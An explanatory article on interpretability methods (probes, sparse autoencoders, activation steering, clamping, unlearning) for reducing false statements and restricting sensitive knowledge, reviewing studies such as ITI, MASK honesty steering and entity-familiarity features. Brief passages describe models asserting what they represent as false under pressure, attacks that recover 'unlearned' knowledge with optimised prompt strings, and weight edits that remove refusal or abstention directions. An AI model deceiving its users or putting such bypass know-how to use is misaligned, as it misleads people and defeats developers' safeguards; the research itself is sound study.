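# Steering and editing internal features of language models to curb false statements and restrict sensitive knowledge

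## How facts are represented inside a language model and how they can be changed

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions fit a very large body of text. To predict text about the world well, the model has to encode somewhere in those weights that Paris is in France and that penicillin kills bacteria, because it has no separate table of facts. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, can find traces of this knowledge in the numbers a model computes as it runs, where some patterns track a topic, a familiar name or the truth of a sentence. Changing those patterns often changes what the model writes.

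Some researchers steer or edit a model's internal features to make it state fewer falsehoods. Others use the same tools to keep a model from giving out sensitive knowledge, such as hazardous biology, a private person's details or facts that a government censors. These tools would work as well for planting a falsehood as for correcting one.

### From tokens to the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the list has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the smallest GPT-2. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the old content in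 the sum. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) writes the step for layer i as

r(i) ≈ r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where a is the attention output and m the MLP output. This running sum is the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and token is an activation, written h below.

When a language model processes the prompt "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the city of", the vector for "Bridge" in the lowest layer encodes little beyond the word itself. Attention then adds information from "Golden" and "Gate", so in later layers the activation can represent one particular bridge in California. The model uses the final layer's activation at the last token, "of", to score every token in the vocabulary, and "San" should score highest. The fact is therefore stored lastingly in the weights and represented temporarily in the activations they produce from this prompt,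 and an intervention can act on either.

### Directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

Reading an activation entry by entry reveals little because single neurons respond in unrelated contexts. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) summarises the usual explanation, superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A direction is a vector in activation space. A space of several hundred dimensions has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so concepts can share the space with little interference. A feature is a direction or unit that tracks a recognisable concept. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis, though it has worked well in practice.

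The simplest methods for finding a direction use statements labeled true or false. One method trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations for these statements. A typical probe computes w·h + b, where h is the activation vector, w is the learned direction, and b is a learned number. It classifies a statement as true if the result is positive. Another method subtracts the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones, which gives a direction without training a classifier.

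A probe shows what someone can read from a model's activations. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, separates this from the stronger claim that changing the activations along the probe's direction changes the answer for the right reason. Huang lists checks that help test the stronger claim, including statements with reversed labels, paraphrases that keep the fact, and changes of equal size in random directions. The random changes serve as a comparison because any large enough change disrupts a model.

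Probes find only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without labels. It is a separate, simpler network that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model alone. An encoder turns the activation into a long list of feature activations z, and a decoder rebuilds the original from them:

z_i = ReLU(w_i·h + b_i)

ĥ = b + Σ z_i d_i

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or positive. The vector d_i is feature i's decoder direction, and z_i d_i is its contribution to the rebuilt activation ĥ. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained such networks at Anthropic by minimising

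‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i ‖d_i‖.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity so that few features are on at once. Without the factor ‖d_i‖, the network could shrink z_i and lengthen d_i to reduce the second penalty while keeping the same output.

The list of features, called the dictionary, has many more entries than the activation has dimensions. One set of SAEs for GPT-2 has about 32,000 features for 768 dimensions, according to *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026). Templeton and colleagues built three dictionaries for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and the largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token. To learn what a feature tracks, researchers look at the passages that activate it most. One of the Claude features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several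 languages and in photographs.

The reconstruction is never exact, and the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, can be large. Templeton and colleagues report only that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In their largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. The researchers also thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in the model. A search that finds no feature for a hazardous topic is therefore weak evidence that the model contains no information about it.

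### Steering, clamping and ablation

Steering means changing activations while the model runs, with the weights left as they were. The plainest version adds a multiple of a direction:

h' = h + αd

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Clamping instead sets one SAE feature, q, to a chosen value c. The procedure splits h into the reconstruction and the error, swaps z_q d_q for c d_q, and puts the pieces back together. Everything else cancels, which leaves

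h' = h + (c − z_q)d_q.

Clamping a feature to zero is called ablation. The formula leaves the error e, the part of h that the SAE failed to capture, unchanged. Replacing h with the SAE's reconstruction would discard e at every token.

Suppose an activation vector has only two entries, h = (2, 1), and one feature has direction d = (0, 1) and activation 1. The feature contributes (0, 1) to h, and the remaining (2, 0) comes from other sources.

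| Operation | Calculation | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | (2, 1) + (0 − 1)(0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Clamping to −5 | (2, 1) + (−5 − 1)(0, 1) | (2, −5) |
| Steering with α = 4 | (2, 1) + 4(0, 1) | (2, 5) |

At another token the feature might be stronger, say h = (2, 3). Clamping to −5 still gives (2, −5), but steering gives (2, 7), because it adds a fixed amount to the feature instead of setting its value. Researchers also choose at which tokens to apply the edit. Templeton and colleagues clamped at every token, while Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, clamped only where the feature was already active, so that the edit would mostly not affect text on other subjects.

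No text could have set the feature to −5, because ReLU never outputs a negative number. Values outside the natural range are common in practice. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features outside the range they had observed to get an interesting effect. They typically tried values up to ten times the observed maximum in either direction; at around a hundred times, the model tended to break down and repeat one token. Additive steering can also involve large changes. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) describes published experiments that add a vector about twice as long as the activation. In the example, h has length √5, about 2.2, so α = 4 adds a vector nearly twice as long as h.

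Strong steering may work through mechanisms the model does not ordinarily use, so Che and Li tested features at values taken from real inputs. Their clearest success was with grammar in Pythia-70M, a very small open model in which earlier researchers had identified 147 features that track whether a subject is singular or plural. Che and Li copied the values of these features from a sentence opening with a singular noun into the matching plural sentence. The model's preference between verb forms such as "is" and "are" shifted by about 95% of the natural difference, and copying in the other direction removed about as much. Other researchers had linked a different set of features to declining questions about unfamiliar entities. Exchanging the values of those features produced only a small fraction of the natural change in behaviour, although strong steering had a large effect. Steering can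 thus control a behaviour without showing how the model normally produces it. Control may be enough for a safety measure, but developers then cannot rely on the edit to work well on inputs unlike those tested.

An edit's effect also depends on which layers and tokens it changes. Che and Li fitted a direction for refusing instructions. Setting it to zero at one layer and one token lowered refusals on 100 prompts by 5 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45 points.

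### Four places to intervene

Changing activations at run time is the lightest option. It requires code that can access the model's internals, and stopping that code restores the original model. Clamping also requires an SAE for the right layer. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but trained ones can be downloaded for some models. Google's Gemma Scope 2, for example, covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

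A weight edit is a targeted, lasting change to a model's parameters meant to alter one fact. For example, a small change to a single weight matrix can make the model give a different answer about a given subject. The edited model runs without extra code, and any copy of its weights includes the edit.

Unlearning is broader. It changes a trained model so that it no longer shows a whole body of chosen knowledge. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, define the target as the model that would have resulted from training without the unwanted data. Retraining from scratch costs too much, so developers approximate. The best-known approximation, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards on the unwanted text and makes its words less likely. Left to itself this soon ruins the model, and most versions add a second term that holds behaviour steady on text worth keeping:

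L = L_forget + λ L_retain.

The choice of text for the second term matters a good deal, because it protects only what it resembles.

Finally, a feature can guide further training. A probe or SAE feature scores the model's answers during training, and the training rewards answers that score well. The finished model runs without this scoring. The risk is that training may change the activations used for scoring but leave the model's behaviour much the same.

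Developers can also influence a model's answers without editing its internal representations, by adding documents or instructions to the prompt or by blocking words in the output. These methods often require fewer resources, so an internal method needs some advantage over them to be worth using.

### Why a model states something false

Two identical wrong answers can have different causes, and the cause decides which tool has a chance.

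A model may lack a fact because the event happened after training or because the training text contained too little about an obscure person. Steering the model along a direction in activation space cannot supply the missing fact. The model can abstain, which means declining to answer a factual question because it does not know the answer, or someone can give it the information. In one comparison that Huang reports, adding search results to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by 47 percentage points on a test that includes questions about changing facts and questions with false premises.

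Language models also learn false beliefs that people repeat in the text used for training. A common way to detect guessing is to ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers, but this misses learned misconceptions because the model confidently gives the same wrong answer each time. If the model's internal representation of truth includes the same error, steering along a "truth" direction may strengthen the misconception. A weight edit can insert the correct fact, but only if someone knows which fact is wrong.

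A falsehood can also come from a document in the prompt. Huang gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. Copying that name is wrong if the user asks who holds the office today, but right if the user asks who holds it according to the passage. A method that makes a model follow its documents more closely will therefore also make it more likely to repeat a wrong date in them. Preventing these errors requires changing when the model relies on the document rather than its stored knowledge, and no general setting suits every task.

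A model can also write something that contradicts what it represents as true. In these cases, a probe on the activations classifies a statement as false even though the model asserts it, perhaps because the prompt called for deception or the user seemed to want a certain answer. Steering is most promising here because the correct information is already present in the activations. However, this kind of contradiction is easy to over-diagnose. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and deception but warned against reading much into their existence, because a model needs to represent lies just to follow a novel in which a character tells one.

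Researchers can partly separate these causes by experiment. Huang suggests giving the model a verified passage, then a plausible false one, and then moving the passage around in the prompt. If the model answers correctly once it has the verified passage, this suggests that it lacked the fact or recalled it poorly. Following the false passage just as readily shows that the model does not check its sources.

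### Judging an intervention

Three questions apply to every intervention of this kind: did the output change, what else changed, and is the knowledge gone or only unexpressed?

Even a change in the output can be hard to interpret. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, a method that compares a model's early and late layers raised the share of LLaMA-33B's answers judged both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%, but the share judged true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Huang's breakdown shows that the combined score rose because the share of informative answers increased from 69.0% to 92.4%. Answering fewer questions can also make a model look more truthful. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong, and after an intervention answers only 50 and gets 15 wrong. It makes half as many errors, but 30% of its answers are still wrong.

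Collateral damage is the loss of knowledge or ability that the intervention was meant to leave alone. Researchers usually test for it with exam questions on unrelated subjects and by measuring the model's prediction error on ordinary text, but these checks can miss a good deal. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment that puts a question about "forgotten" material next to a harmless one in the same prompt. The unlearned model then often fails the harmless question too, which evaluators don't see when they ask the two questions separately.

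The third question depends on the difference between suppression, which stops a model from expressing knowledge, and removal, after which nobody can recover that knowledge from the model. Clamping and steering only suppress knowledge, since they leave the weights unchanged. Gradient ascent is meant to remove it, but Ren and colleagues conclude that in practice it mostly suppresses it. In studies they review, unlearned models gave the correct answer when the prompt contained only part of the original question, and one attack recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge by appending optimised strings to the prompts. No theory currently guarantees that any such method removes anything from a large model. A later survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), warns that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal.

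Researchers usually check for missing knowledge with a relearning test, in which they train the model briefly and see whether the knowledge returns. The training data must not contain the answers, because the model could simply learn them from it. A careful test therefore trains on one set of facts and tests on an independent set. Attacks must also not supply the content they are meant to extract. One powerful kind gives the model optimised vectors in place of words, and Ren and colleagues cite evidence that it can produce text that was not in the model's training data.

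Researchers disagree on when knowledge counts as erased. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts it as erased when no prompt, password or trigger brings it back without a change to the weights. Several standard unlearning methods meet that criterion, and the paper's own readout of hidden knowledge drops to the level of items the model never knew. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) comes close to the opposite conclusion, finding that the stage that turns activations into words can stop expressing sensitive content while the activations still contain it. The conflict may be partly due to the measurement methods, since a readout can rule out only the knowledge it is able to detect. The first paper also accepts that light further training can restore some of the unlearned knowledge, which means that knowledge had not been removed in the stricter sense.

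How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Gemma or Llama, publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. A clamp on such a model is a few lines of separate code, which whoever runs the model can delete. With a hosted service, the company runs the model on its own machines and users only send and receive text, so they cannot access the activations or switch the clamp off. Farrell and colleagues say that their own method leaves the original knowledge in the weights, but that the clamp may still prevent harmful outputs from a model that people can reach only through a hosted service.

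Changes to the weights are part of the published file, which makes them harder to remove, but anyone who downloads the file can also train the model further. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks protections by how much access to the model they can withstand. Suppressing a behaviour works against outsiders who use the model in ordinary ways, but only true forgetting, which the survey calls an open challenge, would work against someone with full access to the weights. Users of a hosted service can only reword their questions, which sometimes works. The operator of an open-weight model can also reverse the sign in the steering formula and amplify the feature that the developer meant to suppress.

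## Adding a truthfulness direction while the model answers

If a model's activations separate true statements from false ones, one direct way to use this is to push the activations towards the "true" side while the model writes. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) did this with LLaMA-7B, an open model with seven billion weights that is very weak by today's standards. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the method, usually shortened to ITI, as a baseline. Steering has become a busy research area. Of the 48 works on internal states in Huang's review, 29 date from 2026, though Huang deliberately concentrated on steering.

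Li and colleagues started from the finding that probes on LLaMA-7B's activations classified answers as true or false with an accuracy about 40 percentage points above the model's accuracy when it wrote its own answers. They took this as a sign that the model often has the right answer available but fails to give it. The comparison favors the probe, because guessing gives 50% accuracy on true-or-false classification but not on freely written answers.

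### How the intervention works

The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a short vector, which the layer adds to the residual stream. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Li and colleagues joined test questions to candidate answers to make 5,918 pairs, each labeled true or false. They ran each pair through the model and recorded every head's vector at the last token, then trained a separate probe for each head on four fifths of the pairs. On the remaining fifth, the probes for many heads did no better than chance, while the best probe, for a head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy. ITI ranks the heads by this accuracy and changes only the top K. Li and colleagues chose K = 48, which is under 5% of the heads.

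Each chosen head needs a direction, θ. Li and colleagues tried the probe's own weights and the difference in averages between true and false answers. The difference in averages worked better, so they used it for most of their results. They then measured σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and replaced the head's output z with

z' = z + ασθ.

The factor σ scales the shift to each head, so a head whose output varies widely along θ gets a larger shift than one whose output varies little. Li and colleagues chose a strength of α = 15 by trial. With σ = 0.2, this strength moves the output by 3. The same shift applies at every token the model generates.

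Fifteen standard deviations is a very large push, but random directions at a strength of 20 raised the model's main test score only from 30.5 to 31.2. Steering only a few selected heads also helped, scoring 42.3, compared with a best score of 35.4 for steering all heads in the same set-up.

Because the shifts never change, those within a layer add up to one constant vector. Developers can store that vector in the layer's bias, a constant the layer adds to its output. Li and colleagues published a version of LLaMA 2 with the shift built in. Other researchers train a model on its steered activations.

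### What TruthfulQA measures

Li and colleagues took their questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions, in 38 categories such as superstitions, conspiracies and weather. One question asks what happens if you smash a mirror. Each question comes with several true and several false reference answers.

In the main test, the model writes a free answer, and two specially trained versions of GPT-3 judge it, one for truth and one for informativeness. The score is the share of answers judged true multiplied by the share judged informative. If only truth counted, a model could get a perfect score by always answering "I have no comment", and the standard prompt includes an instruction to give that answer unless certain. In a separate multiple-choice test, the model doesn't write an answer. It gets a point if it assigns a true answer a higher probability than any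 of the false ones.

The results in the table are percentages. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B trained further to follow instructions. "Examples in the prompt" means the prompt contained TruthfulQA questions with correct answers.

| Model and method | True × informative | True | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
| with fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 |
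| with ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 |
| with examples in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| with examples and ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 | 27.8 |
| Alpaca with ITI | 65.1 | 66.6 | 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 | 33.3 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 74.0 | 88.6 | 38.9 |

Alpaca's jump from 32.5% to 65.1% is the best-known result. For plain LLaMA-7B, though, putting examples in the prompt worked better than ITI when both could use the same 5% of the questions, and it needs no access to the model's internals. Adding ITI on top gained another two points. (The Alpaca and Vicuna runs used about half the questions to find the directions, so their gains are not directly comparable with LLaMA's.)

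With steering, Vicuna's share of true answers rose by 33 points, but its share of informative answers, found by dividing the first column by the second, fell from about 93% to 84%. Li and colleagues found that stronger steering makes the model say "I have no comment" more often, and that the combined score first rises with α and then falls. They leave the choice of strength to the user, who may care more about avoiding false answers or about getting an answer at all. Steering also made Vicuna worse at predicting ordinary text. Its loss rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which means that it gave the actual next token roughly half the probability it had given before. Li and colleagues call such increases relatively low, but this one seems large.

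Scores in the multiple-choice column change much less than those in the others. With ITI, LLaMA-7B wrote many more true answers but was hardly better at ranking a true answer above the false ones. This pattern is more likely if ITI changes how the model answers than if it changes what the model knows. A cautious or sceptical manner raises TruthfulQA scores a lot because many of the questions contain a trap.

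Individual answers also show that the score follows knowledge only loosely. Asked which cities get more rain than Seattle, the unsteered model named New York and Miami. After steering, it gave only Seattle's rainfall. Li and colleagues list this as a change from false to true, even though Miami is one of the reference answers. They also list the steered answer that winters in London and New York are similar as newly true, although the reference says that New York's are colder and snowier. Other changes are real corrections. After steering, for example, the model no longer predicted seven years of bad luck for a broken mirror and instead said that the pieces will break.

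A comparison with a larger model supports the same conclusion. LLaMA-7B with examples and ITI came close to the 53% that Li and colleagues list for the 65-billion-weight LLaMA, without acquiring the larger model's knowledge.

There is some evidence that the effect extends beyond misconceptions. Li and colleagues applied the same directions, without new tuning, to three other tests. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA (quiz questions), and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). On the first two tests, the model only had to prefer the correct answer to a false one written by GPT-4, which is easier than recalling the correct answer.

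### Truthfulness and honesty

A statement is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the speaker, here the model, represents as true. A model that represents Sydney as the capital of Australia is therefore honest when it answers "Sydney", although the answer is false. It would be dishonest if it correctly answered "Canberra" only because the user seemed to want that answer. Li and colleagues wanted to close a gap in honesty, between what a model represents as true and what it outputs, but TruthfulQA compares answers only with the world. It cannot distinguish a model that has absorbed a misconception from one that repeats the misconception despite representing it as false.

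MASK, a 2025 benchmark, tests honesty separately from accuracy. For each factual proposition, a neutral prompt asks for the model's view and a pressure prompt gives it a reason to state something false. An evaluator then checks whether the two answers agree. MASK counts a model as honest if it gives the same wrong answer to both prompts. Because it compares only outputs, it would miss a model that gave the same false answer both times while representing something else internally.

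Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, used MASK to test how steering should be spread over a model's layers. They wrote pairs of prompts designed to bring out honest and dishonest behaviour and took the difference between the two activations in each pair. The main axis along which these differences vary became the layer's steering direction. Most earlier methods steer at a single layer. Góral and colleagues steered at all of them, with a strength that follows a bell curve over depth:

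α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − c)² / 2s²).

Here ℓ is the layer, c is the centre of the curve and s is its width. If the curve is centred at layer 16 with a width of 4, layer 16 gets the full push, layers 12 and 20 get about 61% of it, and layers 8 and 24 get about 14%.

They tested seven open models with 1 to 14 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Llama-3.1-8B improved most, from an honesty score of 20.8 to 38.0. In three other models single-layer steering gave very uneven results:

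| Model | No steering | Single layer | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

Góral and colleagues report that the bell curve beat both alternatives in six of the seven models, although in their conclusion they count five wins over single-layer steering. In two models, they also kept the total strength fixed and distributed it evenly, randomly or over a block of neighbouring layers. The bell curve did better than all three, so the gain does not come only from stronger steering.

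The gains over no steering are probably somewhat too high, because Góral and colleagues chose their settings on a quarter of MASK and then included that quarter in the reported scores. Single-layer steering had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two methods is fairer. A language model judged all the answers. The experiments also focus on MASK, so they show little about how steering affects other abilities. Even with the best score in the table, 40.7, the models are still far from honest under pressure.

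### Detecting truth and changing the answer

Early results from ITI suggested that a direction that detects truth well can be a poor one for steering. LLaMA-7B scored 34.8 on the combined measure when the direction was the probe's weights, and 42.3 when it was the difference in averages. Li and colleagues concluded that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text.

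Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, examined this in three newer models: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They computed a whole range of directions between a probe and the mean difference,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the mean difference, the same difference in averages that ITI uses, Σ describes how activations vary among answers with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a probe that discounts noisy directions. As λ grows, w_λ approaches Δμ itself.

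For example, suppose an activation has two entries, and true and false answers differ on average by (1, 1), but the variance within each group is 1 for the first entry and 9 for the second. With λ = 0, the formula gives a direction proportional to (1, 1/9). This works for detection because the second entry is too noisy to help much. But the model may use both entries to produce an answer, and a push along (1, 1/9) hardly changes the second, while a push along (1, 1) changes both.

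A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at equal side effect, measured as the change in the model's next-word predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences. In all three models, the best detector of truth was near the probe end of the range, while the best steering direction was closer to Δμ. At the same side effect, the best probe widened the margin between the true answer and the strongest false one only 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did. They found the same pattern for a second concept, whether a review is positive or negative. When they repeated the comparison across layers, the pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

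The size of the difference is less certain than its existence. Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the steering prompt so that the prompt matched the texts used for the probe. Δμ then lost most of its effect in Gemma, and the direction near the best probe steered 1.3 times as strongly as Δμ. The best steering direction was still closer to Δμ than the best probe was. They measured truthfulness only on TruthfulQA and only by the answer margin, which can grow without the answer changing.

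The probe direction also usually carried over to another model better than the mean-difference direction did. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between each pair of models on neutral text. Probes moved through this map kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probe. The mean difference kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect, and in 11 of 12 cases it kept less than the probe did. Some of that loss may come from the map, which fits neutral text better than the texts used to test the concepts.

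For Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, the mean difference itself is too crude. If activations on true and false answers have the same average but a different spread, the mean difference is zero and there is nothing to add. Their method, HiDRA, multiplies the activation h by a fixed random matrix A, which expands it to 8,192 or 16,384 entries. It then applies a function f that leaves positive entries alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.7. Differences in spread now show up as differences in the averages, so HiDRA computes a mean difference d in this larger space, adds it and reverses the steps:

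h' = A⁺f⁻¹(f(Ah) + αd),

where A⁺ maps the result back to the original size. Undoing f enlarges a push on entries that are negative, so the same d moves different activations by different amounts. ITI, by contrast, adds the same vector every time.

Pham and colleagues compared HiDRA against no steering and against Mean-AcT, an existing method based on mean differences. In Llama-3-8B, the combined TruthfulQA score was 34.9% without steering, 37.1% with Mean-AcT and 39.1% with HiDRA. In Gemma-2-2B, the best HiDRA setting raised the score from 38.5% to 42.7%, but the share of true answers fell from 70.0% to 67.5%. As with the LLaMA-33B result in the previous section, the combined score rose only because more answers were informative.

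These differences also amount to only a few answers. Pham and colleagues took 81 TruthfulQA questions and used some of them to find the direction. The unsteered and Mean-AcT truth scores are all multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests a test set of about 40 questions. Llama's rise from 45.0% to 57.5% true answers would then be about five more true answers. Pham and colleagues also tried eleven steering strengths and reported the best one for each method.

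### Uncertain and confident errors

Multi-step reasoning is a harder setting for a fixed direction, because the activations change with each step of the argument. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, therefore calculate a new direction at every token. Their method, USteer, uses no labels for truth. It takes the activation at one of the later layers and applies the model's final scoring step early, which shows the token that is currently in the lead. It then measures how closely the activation, rescaled as z, lines up with the output vector w of that token:

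g(z) = (w·z)² / ‖z‖².

A high value indicates confidence. USteer finds the direction in which g rises fastest and moves the activation a short way along it.

Liu and colleagues tested USteer on two sets of everyday reasoning questions and two sets of mathematical problems. Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 4.8 points in Llama-3.2-1B, by 0.4 to 2.2 in Qwen-2.5-3B and by 0.2 to 3.1 in Qwen-2.5-14B. In Qwen-3-32B, which was already above 75% on all four sets, it rose by at most half a point. On the first three models, they also compared USteer with ITI and two other methods, and USteer scored best in 7 of the 12 comparisons. ITI's results ranged from a gain of 3.5 points to a loss of 1.4. USteer added about 2% to the running time of the 1B model, while their implementation of ITI added more than 75%.

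Most of these gains are within the margin of error, which is about 6 points on the two smaller test sets and 2 to 3 on the larger ones. Liu and colleagues say that the results do not establish statistical significance when the model always picks its most probable token. With random sampling, the gains on one test set were consistent over repeated runs, but those runs all used the same questions. The largest gain, 4.8 points, came on a test where the confidence score barely distinguished the 1B model's correct answers from its wrong ones, so either that gain is partly luck or USteer works there for some reason other than the one proposed.

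Increasing the model's confidence helps only if it already favors the correct answer. For Llama-3.2-1B, the net gain was 2.6 points over all questions and 14.4 points on the 5% where the model was least confident. Liu and colleagues warn that when the model is confidently wrong, the method may strengthen the error.

Sadeghi and Becker found the same limit when steering towards abstention. They gave their three models 4,000 factual questions from PopQA and collected six answers to each. To get the direction for "unknown", they took the average activation on questions where all six answers were wrong and subtracted the average on questions where at least one was correct. The direction therefore came from the model's own answers, without a search for features that respond to familiar names. They counted a wrong answer as uncertain if at most two of five random samples repeated it and as confident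 if at least four did.

Steering turned many uncertain errors into abstentions. The share of abstentions among them rose by 44 points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction with the same side effect. Among questions the models had answered correctly, the share rose by 7, 3 and 1 points. Steering hardly changed confident errors, where abstentions rose by 5, 4 and 2 points. It also did little to recover facts. In the few cases where the model's main answer was wrong but one of its samples was right, steering produced the correct answer 11%, 3% and 3% of the time, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for the random direction.

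## Features that signal whether the model knows an entity

Sadeghi and Becker found their direction for "unknown" by checking whether the model's answers were right. The name in the question may provide a simpler signal. Models often invent facts about people, films or places they know little about, and a developer could make the model abstain if its activations show that a name is unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found SAE features that respond to familiarity, and steering with them made a model abstain or invent facts. Several later studies have tested what these features do without such strong steering.

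### Finding the features

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, complete statements about each one, such as who directed a film or where a player was born. They labeled an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Some labels are bound to be wrong, because a model can guess a song's genre or know a city well without knowing its elevation.

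They then recorded the activation at the last token of each name, where the model has already combined the parts of the name, and passed it through ready-made SAEs for every layer. For each feature they calculated a separation score,

s = f_unknown − f_known,

where f is the share of entities on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. To find features for known entities, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of entity, so a feature that picked out only obscure basketball players would rank low. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

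The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-entity feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the top unknown-entity feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the unknown-entity feature simply responds to any unexpected token, as these examples suggest it might. On ordinary web text, they found almost no correlation between either feature and the probability the model had given the token, although tokens that activated the unknown-entity feature did tend to be less predictable. They also tried 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles and the known-entity feature on 6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76% and 13%. The features clearly carry information about familiarity, but a detector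 based on Gemma's unknown-entity feature would have missed almost half of the new songs.

Recognising a name also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A model may name a player's team correctly and still give a false birthplace. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked at the end of the question for features whose values differ depending on whether the answer that follows is right or wrong. The best one, in the older Gemma 2B, reached an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC here is the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer higher than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. In ordinary text, this feature responds to phrases about undisclosed information, such as a cause that "remains under investigation".

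### Steering towards abstention or invention

The SAEs were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, before Google trained it to hold conversations and decline some questions. Ferrando and colleagues added the features' directions to the chat version's activations at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. They used a strength α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the activation vector.

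On 100 questions about unknown entities, amplifying the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B abstain almost every time. It also made the model abstain on a question about a famous basketball player, so amplifying it permanently would suppress correct answers too. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it made up an answer when the known-entity feature was amplified. On average, though, the known-entity feature lowered abstention only slightly, and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. Effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama were generally weaker than in the 2B model.

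Ferrando and colleagues also made a lasting version of the edit. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they removed the part that lies along the unknown-entity direction d, scaled to length 1:

W' = W − W d dᵀ.

No layer can then write along d. The edited Gemma abstained much less often when asked about unknown entities. Anyone with the weights of an open model could make this edit, and the edited model would invent facts more readily.

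Part of the explanation lies in attention. Some heads in later layers read the entity's name and carry its attributes to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, for instance, one head promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors". These heads attend less to unknown names than to known ones, and adding the unknown-entity direction makes them attend less even to known names, so less information gets through. Ferrando and colleagues compared this drop with the effect of ten random features. In Gemma 2 2B it was significantly larger in nine of the ten comparisons and in Llama in all ten, but in Gemma 2 9B in only one. (The second-ranked feature in the 9B model did better, with nine.)

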